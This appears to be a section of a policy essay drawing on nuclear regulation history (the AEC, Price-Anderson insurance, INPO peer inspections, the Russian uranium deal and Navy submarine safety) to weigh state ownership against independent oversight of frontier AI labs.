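In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors. The new law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work, judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that one agency could not do all three. One AEC commissioner worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

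The conflict soon affected a decision about an advanced reactor. In January 1956 a group of utilities asked to build it within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they didn't have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's staff was more optimistic, because the utilities had promised to carry out tests. Before the AEC decided, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner in the majority admitted that waiting for better evidence might delay "a very important program."

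The AEC had good advisers, but it was free to ignore them and tried to keep their doubts secret. It refused to show their report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency only if the committee kept it confidential. The reactor's fuel partly melted in 1966, though the accident caused no known harm to the public.

Reactor builders also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped. The Price–Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million per accident. This made the judgment-proof problem a matter of law, since a company would owe nothing above the cap even if it could pay.

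Senator Clinton Anderson used the industry's need for protection as leverage to attach amendments requiring the AEC to publish its advisers' safety reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked the changes but accepted them to get the insurance. An AI company that asks Congress for immunity from lawsuits or protection from state laws gives legislators a similar opportunity.

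Congress later made the industry pay for most of its own coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, which makes it easier for victims to collect.

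The limit is still low for a major disaster. Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. A pool like this might suit medium-sized AI accidents, but with only five labs contributing, each would have to promise about $3 billion to raise $15 billion.

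### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On March 28, 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the problem and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the reports and passed on the lesson. The warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack also failed to reach the people who needed them.

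The Sverdlovsk leak happened five days after the accident at Three Mile Island. Official statements about Three Mile Island were confusing and often contradictory, and around 144,000 people left the area, but the public knew about the accident while it was happening. Fewer than 20 curies of iodine-131 escaped, about one four-hundredth of what Hanford had deliberately released in 1949. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

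A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, while also calling for strict federal ones. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sent about 20 inspectors to each nuclear site every two years, many of them borrowed from other utilities. An inspection took five or six weeks, including about two at the plant. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

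The industry's insurer could see the grades and charged badly rated plants more, which added financial pressure to the embarrassment. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the expertise gap common among government inspectors. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, less than $1 million per reactor.

INPO's best-known success also depended on the government's power to close a plant. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

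The oil-spill investigators also found cases where self-policing had no such power behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman judged the program a failure and ended it during the 2008 financial crisis. Electric utilities persuaded regulators to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

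Even two layers of oversight can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC had let the owner delay the inspection shutdown that revealed the damage, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to save the owner money. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, had already accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems continue for years.

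INPO's inspections may now be giving officials a reason to inspect less. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reported that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections. But joining INPO is voluntary, and only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined its program for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which has Sam Altman's support, hoped to join. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned that reforms meant to speed up the NRC must not damage public confidence in its independence. If the government relies on INPO while new companies decline to join, those companies could get less oversight from both.

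### A disarmament deal in private hands

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian nuclear weapons over 20 years. Russia would dilute it into reactor fuel before shipping it. The US government chose the US Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which it then owned, to make the purchases. USEC also made reactor fuel, so every Russian shipment competed with its own production. The government sold USEC to private investors in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion and left it in charge of the deal.

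The price of reactor fuel then fell, making the deal less profitable. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that USEC considered resigning in 1999 unless the government paid it $200 million. USEC said that its priority was to stay profitable and maximize value for shareholders. A 1998 presidential order had required officials to prepare a procedure for replacing USEC, but they had none when it threatened to leave, or even a year later. The Arms Control Association's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal' Back on Track* reports that USEC dropped the threat on December 1, 1999 without getting the money.

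Neff, who originally proposed the HEU deal, argued in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that USEC's conduct as a private company had often conflicted with the deal's public purpose. The Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’* argues instead that USEC's commercial interests supported the program and that no other American company had the customers and stocks to run it.

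The results partly support USEC. GAO found that it had paid Russia reliably, and officials from three government departments and agencies considered its performance satisfactory. Of five delivery delays by 2000, three happened because Russia couldn't sell the natural uranium it received in return, and a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia caused a fourth. The deal ended in 2013, after all 500 tons had been removed, according to the Columbia Climate School's *Fletcher Newton Oral History* (2026).

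Even so, a company had been able to threaten a disarmament program because its profits fell, and the government was unprepared to replace the company. Part of the conflict existed before the sale, because USEC already had commercial interests as a state company. Privatization added shareholders, and managers had to worry about their losses as the stock fell by over 60 percent in about two years. A government that relied on one AI company for an essential security task would have the same weakness unless it had already arranged a replacement.

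### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI began in companies that serve hundreds of millions of people, so a state monopoly would have to take over or shut down existing businesses. Congress didn't have to do this when it created a government monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946, because nuclear weapons had begun in secret government projects whose main customer was the military. Civilian reactors are a closer comparison, because companies sell their output and the public shares the danger. But a utility sells the same electricity year after year, while a lab sells a new and less familiar product every few months.

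The other large difference is that model weights are easy to copy, whereas enriched uranium is hard to make and taking it leaves the owner with less. The owner of stolen weights still has them and may not notice the theft. Computing power is easier to control, partly because it has few suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. The largest data centers are also expensive and easy to see, so a government could watch for huge training runs somewhat as the 1946 consultants wanted to watch for uranium mines.

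The warning would be less clear with AI chips, because ordinary businesses have good reasons to own thousands of them, whereas under the consultants' plan an unauthorized mine was suspicious whatever its owner said. Belfield also concedes that the approach would lose much of its value if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Controlling chips does little about a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

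The consultants insisted that overseers know as much as operators, so they wanted the authority to do its own research. This requirement applies strongly to AI because the technology changes so fast, and a public AI institute would also need to run its own experiments.

AI labs would find INPO's method harder to copy. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so their managers could inspect one another without gaining a competitive advantage, but an inspector from Google might learn OpenAI's most valuable training methods. The oil-spill investigators saw a similar problem with trade secrets in offshore drilling, and warned that companies would also need assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't bring antitrust claims. AI labs could use independent inspectors instead of rivals' staff and still show each other the grades. The utilities also knew that one bad accident could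 ruin all of them, whereas an AI lab might hope to gain customers from a rival's accident, at least until governments restricted every lab in response.

### Ownership or independent oversight

The table includes one case of state custody that went well. The US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to accidents between 1915 and 1963. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy split responsibility for safety. The managers who controlled cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and a third group enforced the rules. When the oil-spill commission reported in 2011, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under this system.

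| Case | Owner | Operator | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, from 1944 | US government | DuPont, then General Electric | The Army, then the AEC, which both wanted plutonium | Large secret releases |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | US government | Air Force | Weapons engineers, in secret | A hydrogen bomb came close to exploding |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet state | Soviet military | Nobody outside the Soviet state | At least 66 deaths |
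| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utilities | A private utility | The NRC | Partial meltdown with very little harm to health |
| Russian uranium deal, after 1998 | Private shareholders | USEC | A committee of federal officials | A threat to quit, but the deal was completed |
| Navy submarines, after 1963 | US government | US Navy | Separate authorities within the Navy | No certified submarine lost |

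These cases offer little evidence that state ownership makes a dangerous technology safe, and more for separating the people who want results from those who can stop the work. The Navy managed this inside a single state organization, while the AEC failed to do it as a regulator of private companies. The separation must also come with real power to stop the work, which Jones lacked when he wrote a damning memo and the AEC's advisers lacked when they objected to a reactor.

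In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies this idea to a possible government takeover of AI development. She recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk wouldn't also be measuring it. She takes no position on whether the takeover should happen, but warns that a careless version could damage national security more than leaving AI in private hands.

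The table can't prove that separation caused the better outcomes. Wartime haste explains much of what happened at Hanford, and a power plant has different dangers from a bomb. Three Mile Island had an independent regulator and still melted down. In 1969 the AEC, despite its conflict of interest, had approved the design of the strong building that contained the radiation. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test.

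The cases are also not a random sample. They are all famous, several of them because a government failed. Governments have rarely let private companies keep nuclear weapons, so there is no private record to compare with Goldsboro. Private control would look much worse if the sample included the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which came from a plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and killed thousands of people. Secrecy also distorts the sample in both directions, because some failures are still classified, as are some of the occasions when an official prevented one. None of these technologies has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from AI, so the cases can show which arrangements handled smaller accidents better, but not which would prevent the largest.
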